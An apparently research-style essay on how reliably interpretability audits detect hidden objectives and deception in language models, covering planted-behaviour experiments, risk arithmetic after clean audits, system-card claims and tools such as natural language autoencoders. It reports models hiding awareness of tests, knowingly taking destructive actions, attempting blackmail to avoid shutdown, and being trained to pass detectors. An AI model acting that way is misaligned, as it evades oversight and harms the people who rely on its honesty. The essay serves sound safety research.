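A claim that a class of mechanisms is absent covers every mechanism in that class, including those nobody has thought of planting. Even if the helper version of text completion finds 86.6 per cent of behaviours in one group of document-trained models, it could still miss most behaviours that arose in some other way. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their training methods best matches the difficulty of auditing future models.

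Players of these games also usually know there is something to find, so they have a reason to keep looking. An auditor of a new model doesn't know whether there is, and has to decide when to stop. Finding one objective doesn't show that the model has no others. The researchers didn't remove any quirks Llama already had before planting their own, so the agent may also find problems that nobody planted.

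### The same habit, planted seven ways

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model further on data about that behaviour alone. This narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues measured the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' internal states. They amplified this difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's internal states as it wrote, which often exposed the planted behaviour.

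Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem. In an earlier draft, they trained two of their kinds of model only on data related to the secret, and tools that read a model's internals worked unrealistically well on the models with a secret word. For the new version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat data, and those tools were largely ineffective when the auditor demanded the word directly.

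Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting matters. They used two small models with about a billion parameters each and three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in any military context. They planted each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that different versions showed it about equally often, nearly all within six percentage points of a reference version. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one version only because the habit was stronger there.

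The detection rate depended heavily on how the habit was planted. Activation oracles identified it 41.1 per cent of the time on average, but only 10.8 per cent of the time with the most realistic method. That method alters one of the original training stages rather than retraining a finished model. It changes part of the data in the stage where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

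Copying a habit from one model to another also made it harder to detect. The researchers collected each altered model's answers to questions, then trained a model of a different design on them. Activation oracles identified the habit in these copies only 16.3 per cent of the time, even though the copies showed it about as often as the models they had learned from. This may be because specially written training data has an unnatural style that leaves its own trace, whereas the copies learn from ordinary-looking answers.

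Adding unrelated data did not reliably make the habits harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in an equal amount made the habit clearly harder to find in two cases, easier in two, and about the same in four. But Minder and colleagues had found that even a small amount reliably made habits harder to find. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, though the researchers checked this only for the cake facts.

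Non-uniqueness is therefore a problem for sensitivity too. Two models can show the same habit equally often, yet a tool may find it in one and miss it in the other. Szablewski and colleagues didn't compare the models' algorithms, so the versions might produce the habit in the same way and differ only in the traces that training left. Either way, a detection rate measured on one version may not hold for another.

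The tools also worked best when they could compare a model with the original version, which lacked only the planted behaviour. Developers of a new frontier model often have no such version. It is unclear how far the results apply to larger models or to dangerous behaviours. The researchers expect behaviours learned earlier in training to be even harder to detect.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

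In *Would This Change Your Answer* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues planted nothing. They searched models' answers to real users for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in only one of 30 answers when the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names seem to have caused the mistake.

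The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into a test of explanations. A second language model reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then predicts whether the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. If an interpretability tool explains the behaviour, access to the tool should improve the prediction. The researchers check each prediction by running the edited prompt, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds convincing.

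Karvonen and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a tool that describes internal states in ordinary language. None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied. This was true with predictors from three companies, and it remained true after the team tried to find better prompts and settings for the tools.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but hardly ever described one as the cause of the other. The tool that writes descriptions explicitly stated this link in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

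This may explain why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. A model with a planted secret word may represent that word when nothing in the conversation relates to it, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. In the random-number example, the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake, but they were already in the prompt, so an auditor could not identify them as the cause just by seeing that the model had represented them.

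A hidden objective that arose naturally might more closely resemble a planted one in this respect. A model pursuing it could represent something unrelated to the user's request, and the auditor might notice. The study mostly concerns other kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't show that the tools would fail with such an objective. It also tested only tools that read internal states, not tools that alter the model or its prompt, because altering either would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict.

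An auditor who can edit the prompt and run the model again doesn't need a tool to predict the result. Interpretability tools matter most when no simple edit can settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for those harder cases, where nobody can check whether the tool is right.

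## How much should a clean audit lower the estimate of risk?

A clean audit should lower the estimate of risk by an amount that depends on how likely the audit was to find the danger if it was there. We can calculate the new estimate from the audit's sensitivity s, its false-alarm rate f, and the prior p, which is the probability before the audit that the model contains the dangerous mechanism.

### From sensitivity to risk

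A clean result can come about in two ways. Either the model contains the mechanism and the audit misses it, which has probability p(1 − s), or the model lacks the mechanism and the audit raises no alarm, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The risk that remains is the share of clean results that come about in the bad way:

risk after a clean result = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The values of p, s and f in this section are invented unless a source is named. Suppose p is 5 per cent, s is 80 per cent and f is 5 per cent. Of 10,000 such models, 500 would contain the mechanism. The audit would miss 100 of these and clear 9,025 of the 9,500 harmless models. So 100 of the 9,125 cleared models would be dangerous, and a clean audit lowers the estimated risk from 5 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

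The rule is simpler for odds, the ratio of dangerous to harmless models. A clean result multiplies the odds by (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is about 0.21 here. A reader who put the risk at 50 per cent before the audit would lower it to 17 per cent, and one who started at 1 per cent would lower it to 0.2 per cent. These readers can accept the same audit and still disagree about whether to release the model. An auditor can therefore report the factor and let readers apply it to their own priors.

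The prior must come from outside the audit. In one of its risk assessments, Anthropic bases its prior expectations on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model. It argues separately that its alignment assessment found no dangerous goals and that the model could not have undermined the assessment. The prior expectations correspond roughly to p, the failure to find dangerous goals to the clean result, and the model's inability to undermine the assessment to s.

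The false-alarm rate matters less for a clean result than the sensitivity does. If the auditor lowers the threshold for an alarm so that the sensitivity s rises to 95 per cent and the false-alarm rate f rises to 30 per cent, the risk after a clean result is only 0.4 per cent, but the auditor has to investigate alarms on nearly a third of harmless models. An auditor who wants to avoid false alarms would raise the threshold and get a less informative clean result.

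*CleanScore* (2026) measured this trade-off in a different kind of audit, which checks whether a model does better on the published version of a test question than on other versions. The researchers added advantages of known size to real results and counted how often the audit detected them. With 200 parent questions, their main test detected a ten-point advantage at least 95 per cent of the time, but on a set of school maths problems it detected a five-point advantage only about half the time. A stricter rule for declaring an advantage was much less sensitive, and the paper calls it "a strict filter against false claims and a weak detector". A small advantage may well be present even when that rule finds nothing.

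### Implementations the tools can't detect

A single figure for sensitivity hides the fact that a dangerous mechanism can take many forms. The s in the formula is an average over those forms:

s = w<sub>1</sub>s<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>s<sub>2</sub> + …

where w<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the mechanism has form i if it is present at all, and s<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the audit finds that form.

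Suppose the tools find 80 per cent of the forms that make up half of the probability, and none of those that make up the other half. Then s is 0.5 × 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, and a clean audit lowers the risk from 5 per cent to only about 3.2 per cent. Five sixths of the remaining risk comes from forms the tools cannot detect, so even tools that never missed a form in the covered half would lower the risk only to 2.7 per cent.

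The estimate depends on the total probability of the forms the audit doesn't cover, so an auditor can ignore a thousand exotic forms if together they are very unlikely. But nobody knows how likely each form is in a model that might be deceiving people. In experiments, researchers set these probabilities when they decide which objectives to plant and how. Szablewski and colleagues found that detection rates for the same habit varied widely with the method of planting, so the choice can change s a great deal. An auditor can report the risk under several sets of probabilities, or use the lowest s<sub>i</sub>, since the average, s, cannot be lower. Using the lowest value works only if the auditor has thought of every form.

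### What twenty successes out of twenty show

Even for a single form, auditors must estimate sensitivity from a limited number of planted cases. Suppose they plant a mechanism in 20 models independently and find it every time. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of 20 successes is (1 − m)<sup>20</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when m is about 14 per cent. The auditors can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that they miss fewer than about 14 per cent of such cases. If they had found 19 of the 20, the limit would be about 22 per cent.

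Lower limits on the miss rate require many more cases. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, auditors need 59 cases without a miss. They need 299 to show that it is below 1 per cent, and almost 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent.

The 14 per cent is an upper limit on the miss rate rather than a best guess. If the auditors considered every miss rate equally likely beforehand, their average estimate after 20 successes would be 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. With a prior risk of 5 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a clean audit would then leave a risk of about 0.25 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent at the limit.

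With fewer cases, the range is much wider. In the sabotage game run by Treutlein and colleagues, the auditor caught all three saboteurs and cleared both benign models. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, the average estimates would be 80 per cent for sensitivity and 25 per cent for false alarms, and a clean audit would lower a 5 per cent risk to about 1.4 per cent. But at the unfavourable 95 per cent limit for each rate, the audit would be more likely to clear a dangerous model than a harmless one, and a clean result would raise the risk to about 13 per cent. That increase is hard to believe because the transcripts show clear sabotage, not because of the counts.

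More cases of the same kind would narrow these limits without showing whether the audit works on other kinds. Treutlein and colleagues expect it to be much harder to catch a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes. An auditor might have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated agents do effectively. Similarly, 20 models with the same objective, planted in the same way, may be closer to one case than to 20 for judging whether an audit finds hidden objectives in general.

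### Training a model to pass

The estimate of sensitivity also does not hold if the developer has trained the model to pass the audit. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an Alignment Forum post, gives the example of a developer whose training ideas produce a misaligned model 90 per cent of the time. In this example, a test fails 90 per cent of misaligned models and passes 90 per cent of aligned ones, but a small change to a model's weights is enough to change the model's result.

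If the developer runs the test only after training and discards every model that fails, the formula applies, and a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned, down from 90 per cent. If the developer instead penalises the model during training for failing the test, the risk probably stays at 90 per cent, because a model that would have been detectably misaligned becomes undetectably misaligned. The post presents the second figure as an intuition, since nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect training.

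Real developers often do something between discarding failures and training against them. They use the results of one attempt to decide what to try next, which puts some optimization pressure on the test, though the post argues that this is much closer to discarding failures. A commenter points out that the developer's ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, since alignment may be easy and many of them work, or hard and almost none do. A longer run of failures than the developer expected suggests that alignment is hard, so the prior probability that the next model is misaligned should be higher, and a pass should reassure the developer less.

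### Why a second clean audit may add little

If one audit leaves too much risk, it is natural to run another. Two audits with miss rates m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> will both miss the mechanism with probability m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>, provided their misses are independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of systems with several components, gives the general rule for two checks failing together. In the notation used here, it is

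P(both miss) = m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> + Cov,

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if the misses tend to occur together.

The audit with 40 per cent sensitivity finds 80 per cent of the forms in one half and none in the other. If a second audit has the same sensitivity but misses independently, both miss with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. If it has the same blind spot, both miss all of the uncovered half and 4 per cent of the covered half, which averages 52 per cent. The 16-point difference is the covariance between their misses. The table below shows the risk after several clean audits, with a prior of 5 per cent and a false-alarm rate that stays at 5 per cent for the whole set of audits.

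| Clean audits | Risk if misses are independent | Risk if audits share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 2.7% |

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about alignment methods. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions. They did not include safety evaluations, but the same arithmetic applies to audits.

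Software engineers have studied correlated failures since at least the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the versions vote on each output by majority. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programmers and found that the versions often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of human programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs on a million inputs, and at least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 115 inputs.

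Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But if the failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed less than once on average. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the programs' shared specification. Teams that audit the same model may similarly share a definition of the dangerous mechanism. If that definition covers only strategic deception, for example, every team could correctly report finding none in a model with a harmful trained habit.

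Auditors that are AI models may also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and warns that people may come to rely on AI overseers as this happens. Neither paper measured how often two AI auditors miss the same hidden objective, but both give reason not to assume that their errors are independent.

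Kim and colleagues also used one model to mark other models' answers. The marker overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. An AI auditor could make a similar mistake if it shared a flaw with the model it was auditing.

A less accurate audit can therefore lower the risk more than a second accurate one. Suppose a weaker tool finds nothing in the covered half but finds 40 per cent of the forms in the other half, giving it an overall sensitivity of 20 per cent. Adding it to the original audit lowers the risk to 2.2 per cent. Adding instead a second audit with twice the tool's sensitivity but the same blind spot as the original lowers the risk only to 2.8 per cent. Dung and Mai similarly think research should often favour techniques with different weaknesses over techniques that fail less often.

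### The same calculation for exact recovery

An auditor who aims for exact recovery also has to estimate the probability that the model contains the dangerous mechanism. If the true explanation is among those that passed the audit's tests, this risk is the total probability of the passing explanations that contain the mechanism. For example, if ten equally probable explanations pass and one is dangerous, the risk is 10 per cent. Working out a harmless explanation down to the role of every weight does not lower the risk, because the dangerous one has passed the same tests.

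Further experiments change the estimate of risk only if they change the balance between the dangerous and harmless explanations that remain. Ruling out the dangerous explanation would lower the estimate to zero, while ruling out five of the harmless ones would raise it to 20 per cent, even though the auditor would be closer to knowing the exact algorithm.

The auditor also can't get the probabilities by counting explanations. Suppose one harmless and one dangerous explanation remain and are equally probable, so the risk is 50 per cent. If the auditor writes the harmless one in nine trivially different ways and counts each one, the risk appears to fall to 10 per cent without any new evidence. This could easily happen in practice, since some of the XOR interpretations were near-duplicates.

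Most explanations also leave part of the model unexplained. Suppose an auditor understands the rest perfectly and finds it harmless. This amounts to an audit with no false alarms, whose sensitivity c is the probability that the mechanism, if present, would be in the explained part. The formula becomes

risk = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

With a prior of 5 per cent, a clean audit lowers the estimated risk to about 0.5 per cent if c is 90 per cent, and to about 2.6 per cent if c is 50 per cent.

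The value of c can be much lower than the share of the model that the auditor has explained. An explanation might account for 99 per cent of a model's performance on ordinary text, while a mechanism that acts only in rare situations is as likely to be in the unexplained remainder as in the explained part, so c is only 50 per cent. The risk from the remainder also adds to any uncertainty about the explained part. If the explained part has a 10 per cent risk because ten explanations survive, and the remainder independently has a 2.6 per cent risk, the total is about 12.3 per cent.

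### Does failing to find deception tell us little?

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about a model, but that proving a model contains no circuits for deception is extremely hard. An auditor who finds none might have missed them, and nobody knows whether understanding 90 per cent of the model, or 99, or 99.99, would be enough to rule them out. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but says that failing to show it tells us little.

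Nanda gives several reasons to expect tools to miss things. The tools reconstruct a model's internal states with some error, and researchers have no independent record of the model's computation to check the reconstructions against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules alongside their clearer structure. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the clearer structure, though he is not sure. If they do, c would be higher than the explained share suggests. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools cannot read it.

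One commenter replied that an auditor who understood 99.9 per cent of a model would not have to prove anything about the rest. Developers could run only the part they understood and leave out the 0.1 per cent that might contain deception. Ideally, the reduced model would still be good enough to automate research, or to serve as a trusted overseer while researchers studied the remainder. Developers would not need to estimate c, because the part the auditor did not understand would not run.

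Another commenter agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of the part of a model it was meant to explain, even when that part was tiny. Nanda answered that the understood part might not be as well understood as it seemed. An auditor might read one of a sparse autoencoder's features as "rabbit", for example, but the feature might mean something slightly different, or its exact strength could carry other information. A copy built from these features would then also contain the unexplained information.

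He accepted that a stricter standard of understanding might solve this. Even then, he worried about what could emerge from combining a great many rules that each make sense separately, and he thought there was probably more than a 0.1 per cent chance that a superintelligent model could hide something in a system people thought they understood. He mainly doubted whether anyone could reach 99.9 per cent. That seems the stronger objection for now. The proposal would be a good way around the difficulty of proving a negative, but it requires recovering a whole working model almost exactly.

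Without such a model, how much we learn from a clean result depends on s and f. Suppose a tool finds only 10 per cent of deceptive models but wrongly flags only one harmless model in 1,000. If the initial estimate of risk is 5 per cent, an alarm raises it to 84 per cent, while a clean result lowers it only to about 4.5 per cent. Nanda is therefore right that a tool like this can provide strong evidence of deception, and that a clean result from it means almost nothing.

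He is also right if nobody knows the sensitivity. If it is equally likely to be 10 or 80 per cent, and f is 5 per cent, the auditor has to use the average of 45 per cent, and a clean result leaves a risk of about 3 per cent. If the auditor could show that the sensitivity was 80 per cent, the same result would leave a risk of 1.1 per cent.

That result cuts the risk by more than three quarters, but it would still fall well short of high reliability, which Nanda suggests might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. An audit with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent needs a sensitivity of about 98.2 per cent to lower the risk from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, auditors would have to find 165 independent planted cases without a miss, and those cases would have to be as hard to find as the real mechanism. Auditors could more plausibly meet that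 last condition for a narrow class, such as backdoors inserted by a known method, than for every form of deception that training might produce.

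## What have audits of released models claimed to rule out?

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing the model's abilities and its results in safety tests. Anthropic's cards are long and draw on evidence from inside the models. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's.

### Not found, unlikely or excluded

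An audit can conclude that it found no dangerous mechanism, that one is unlikely, or that it has ruled one out. Anthropic's recent conclusions are of the first two kinds.

Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, for capacity for sabotage, awareness of being evaluated, and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, then reviewed the safety assessment. FoxxeLabs' *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review*, a second-hand account, reports that METR agreed the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought several of Anthropic's claims needed stronger analysis and more experiments.

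Later conclusions appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. "Alignment risk" here means the risk of harm from a model that acts against its developers' intentions.

| Model | Wording of the conclusion | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible" | Unlikely |
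| Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models" | Unlikely |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | "no new concerning alignment properties" | Not found |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | catastrophic risk from misalignment "low rather than very low" | Unlikely, but less so |

Anthropic based its conclusion about Opus 5 on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a model at least as capable overall that it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It found nothing new of concern in Opus 5. If the earlier assessment missed a mechanism that both models have, the comparison would not reveal it.

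Anthropic's September conclusion raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. New evidence can raise an estimate without proving the old one wrong, but it would have refuted a claim to have ruled the risk out. These ratings are not probabilities, so readers cannot put them into the formula for the risk that remains after a clean audit. Anthropic also reports that METR's external testing was consistent with one of its assessments, but that statement comes before the change in alignment risk and doesn't refer to it.

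The internal evidence is more definite about what is present than about what is absent. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that they are transgressive. The model also often recognises when it is being evaluated, and doesn't always say so.

### From numbers to text and back

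One way to look for thoughts that a model doesn't write down is a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method and its use at Anthropic in auditing Opus 4.6. It uses three copies of one language model:

1. The target is the model under study. As it reads or writes, the researchers record an activation, which is the list of numbers that one of its layers holds at one token.
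2. The verbaliser receives this activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description of it, which is less than 500 tokens long.
3. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers.

Training changes the verbaliser and the reconstructor but not the target. If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the aim is to reduce the average squared distance between them:

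loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, and gets a higher reward for a description that leads to a closer reconstruction. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

In a made-up example, if guessing the average gives a loss of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction explained is 0.7. The trained NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

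This objective doesn't require the description to make sense to people. The researchers therefore began by training the verbaliser and reconstructor on summaries written by another Claude model, which brought the fraction explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. They also added a penalty on large changes in how the verbaliser writes. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers' text became garbled even as their reconstructions improved.

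The method has helped find real faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka and long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such data.

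### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to check how often Opus 4.6 suspects a test without writing that it does. They applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses in 16 evaluations. Another language model then judged whether each description referred to a test. They counted a response as aware if any of its 50 descriptions did.

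On 10 of the 16 evaluations, this measure found awareness in more than 5 per cent of responses. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports rates of 16 per cent in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, 26 per cent on a well-known set of programming problems, and below 1 per cent in real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training.

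The 5 per cent threshold is only slightly above the background rate. The measure flagged two of 50 real coding sessions (4 per cent), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Small errors also add up, because a response counts as aware if any of 50 tokens looks aware. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, it would flag about 5 per cent of responses. Rates of 16 and 26 per cent are harder to explain this way, particularly since the same rule gave low rates in real use.

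The researchers also tested whether the measure changed when they tried to change the model's suspicion. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences could be due to chance. In six evaluations, they changed the model's internal state using a direction that represented being tested. Measured awareness rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but it doesn't show that a rate of 20 per cent means the model is suspicious 20 per cent of the time. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

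One evaluation gave the opposite result. It was a blackmail test in which the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected such suspicion. Part of the reason is that 50 tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark didn't mention a test. An auditor who finds no sign of suspicion in the descriptions therefore can't conclude that there was none.

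### Why a false description can give a good reconstruction

A partly false description can still contain what the reconstructor needs. In one example, the model was reading about Korean historical records, and the description included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. The chronicle's name could still point the reconstructor to Korean history and so help it produce roughly the right numbers.

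Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims from descriptions one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. The pattern was too noisy for an auditor to tell from it whether any single claim was true. During training, the reconstructions improved while the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

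The general themes in a description are more reliable than the details. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* puts accuracy at about 64 per cent for themes and 24 per cent for specific quotations or numbers. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. An auditor can check these rates only for claims about the text the model was processing, because there is no independent record of its internal reasoning.

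A description can also mislead by leaving something out. The 20 to 40 per cent of the variance left unexplained could contain a rare but dangerous thought. The verbaliser might also be unable to put some of its input into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, for example, that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its own trigger, and they are uncertain whether an NLA would detect safety-relevant information of that kind. Because the verbaliser is itself a language model, it could also add an inference that the target never made.

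Part of the checking also relies on related models. One Claude model wrote the summaries for the early training, the verbaliser and the reconstructor started as copies of the target, and another Claude model judged whether the descriptions were true. Two people checked 186 of the judgements about test awareness and agreed with 97 per cent of them. That is useful evidence about the judge's reliability, but the people read the same descriptions, so they could not see anything the verbaliser had left out.

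An experiment on the target model can provide more independent evidence. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for a random odd number but also contained a formula rewarding even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model gave odd numbers much more often, which suggests that the description had captured an internal representation of the reward that influenced the answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

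Another case in the audit concerns whether a model intended to deceive. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The absence of earlier references to deception is weaker evidence, because the tool can miss a thought that the model has written down next to the token being examined.

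Using an NLA to search everything a model does would also take too much compute. At about 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take around 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider longer transcripts impractical. Each NLA describes activations from only one layer. In an auditing game with a planted objective, agents with NLAs trained on an earlier layer found the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of runs, but NLAs trained on a later layer did not reveal it. The descriptions also don't show how the model combines information from one layer to the next, so an NLA doesn't recover an algorithm.

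### Words that a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, presented a different way to read a model's unwritten thoughts. The method calculates which words the target model is disposed to use, rather than training a second model to write descriptions.

The calculation starts with a small change to the model's internal state at some layer. This change affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and so makes some words more likely and others less likely. The researchers averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts, because a change that makes the model say "spider" in only one context doesn't necessarily represent spiders. The average for layer ℓ is a matrix called a Jacobian:

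J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ</sub>

Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for each word is then

word scores = W · J<sub>ℓ</sub> · h<sub>ℓ</sub>,

where h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the internal state and W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into scores for words. The words with the highest scores form a list that an auditor can read. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. They call the part of the internal state that a few such word directions can express, usually 25 or fewer, the J-space.

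For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant". The model then answered 6 instead of 8, so it was using the word's representation to work out the answer.

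In the blackmail test, the researchers used the lens to see how Claude Sonnet 4.5 was interpreting the situation before it wrote anything. The words it displayed included "fake" and "fictional" near the beginning, "leverage" as the model read about the affair, and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for a set of words related to tests and fiction, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

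From behaviour alone, an auditor who saw no blackmail in 180 runs could have said with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below about 1.7 per cent. With the signs of suspicion removed, the rate was 7 per cent. The 1.7 per cent limit was valid for a model that suspects a test. The 7 per cent figure may be closer to what the model would do if it believed the situation was real, though it isn't exact, because removing the directions could also have affected other parts of the model's reasoning. The model still refused in most of the runs, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong. The Decoder describes similar evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who found that a model took more covert actions when they removed mentions of a test from its written reasoning and fewer when they added them.

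### What the lens leaves out

The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal state, but an auditor who reads it may see more than 10 per cent of what matters. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents throughout a text, the model could still write fluently and answer simple questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

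This resembles the payroll program in which every payment must pass through one function. If strategic deception requires several steps of reasoning, and all such reasoning passes through the J-space, an auditor could rule it out by checking the J-space without knowing the model's exact algorithm. The experiments make the second condition more plausible but don't establish it, because the tasks they showed to depend on the J-space did not include deception. The lens also captures only part of the J-space, because each direction stands for a single token and many important concepts take several. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens's lists are mostly unreadable.

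The first condition may fail for harmful habits. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it continued in fluent Spanish. Both tasks used the model's knowledge of the language, but only the first depended on the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations* warns that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way. The model that learned to criticise loan applicants of certain nationalities could be an example.

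Even when a relevant word appears, it can be hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues examined what appears to be the same scenario as the sum with the rigged calculator. The lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result came back and "secret" immediately after it, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found references to deception only later, at the answer. The earlier words could point to a plan to conceal the result. But Gurnee and colleagues attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described the model's tool calls as private, and the same instruction could explain "secret". An auditor can't establish or rule out a plan to deceive from this evidence.

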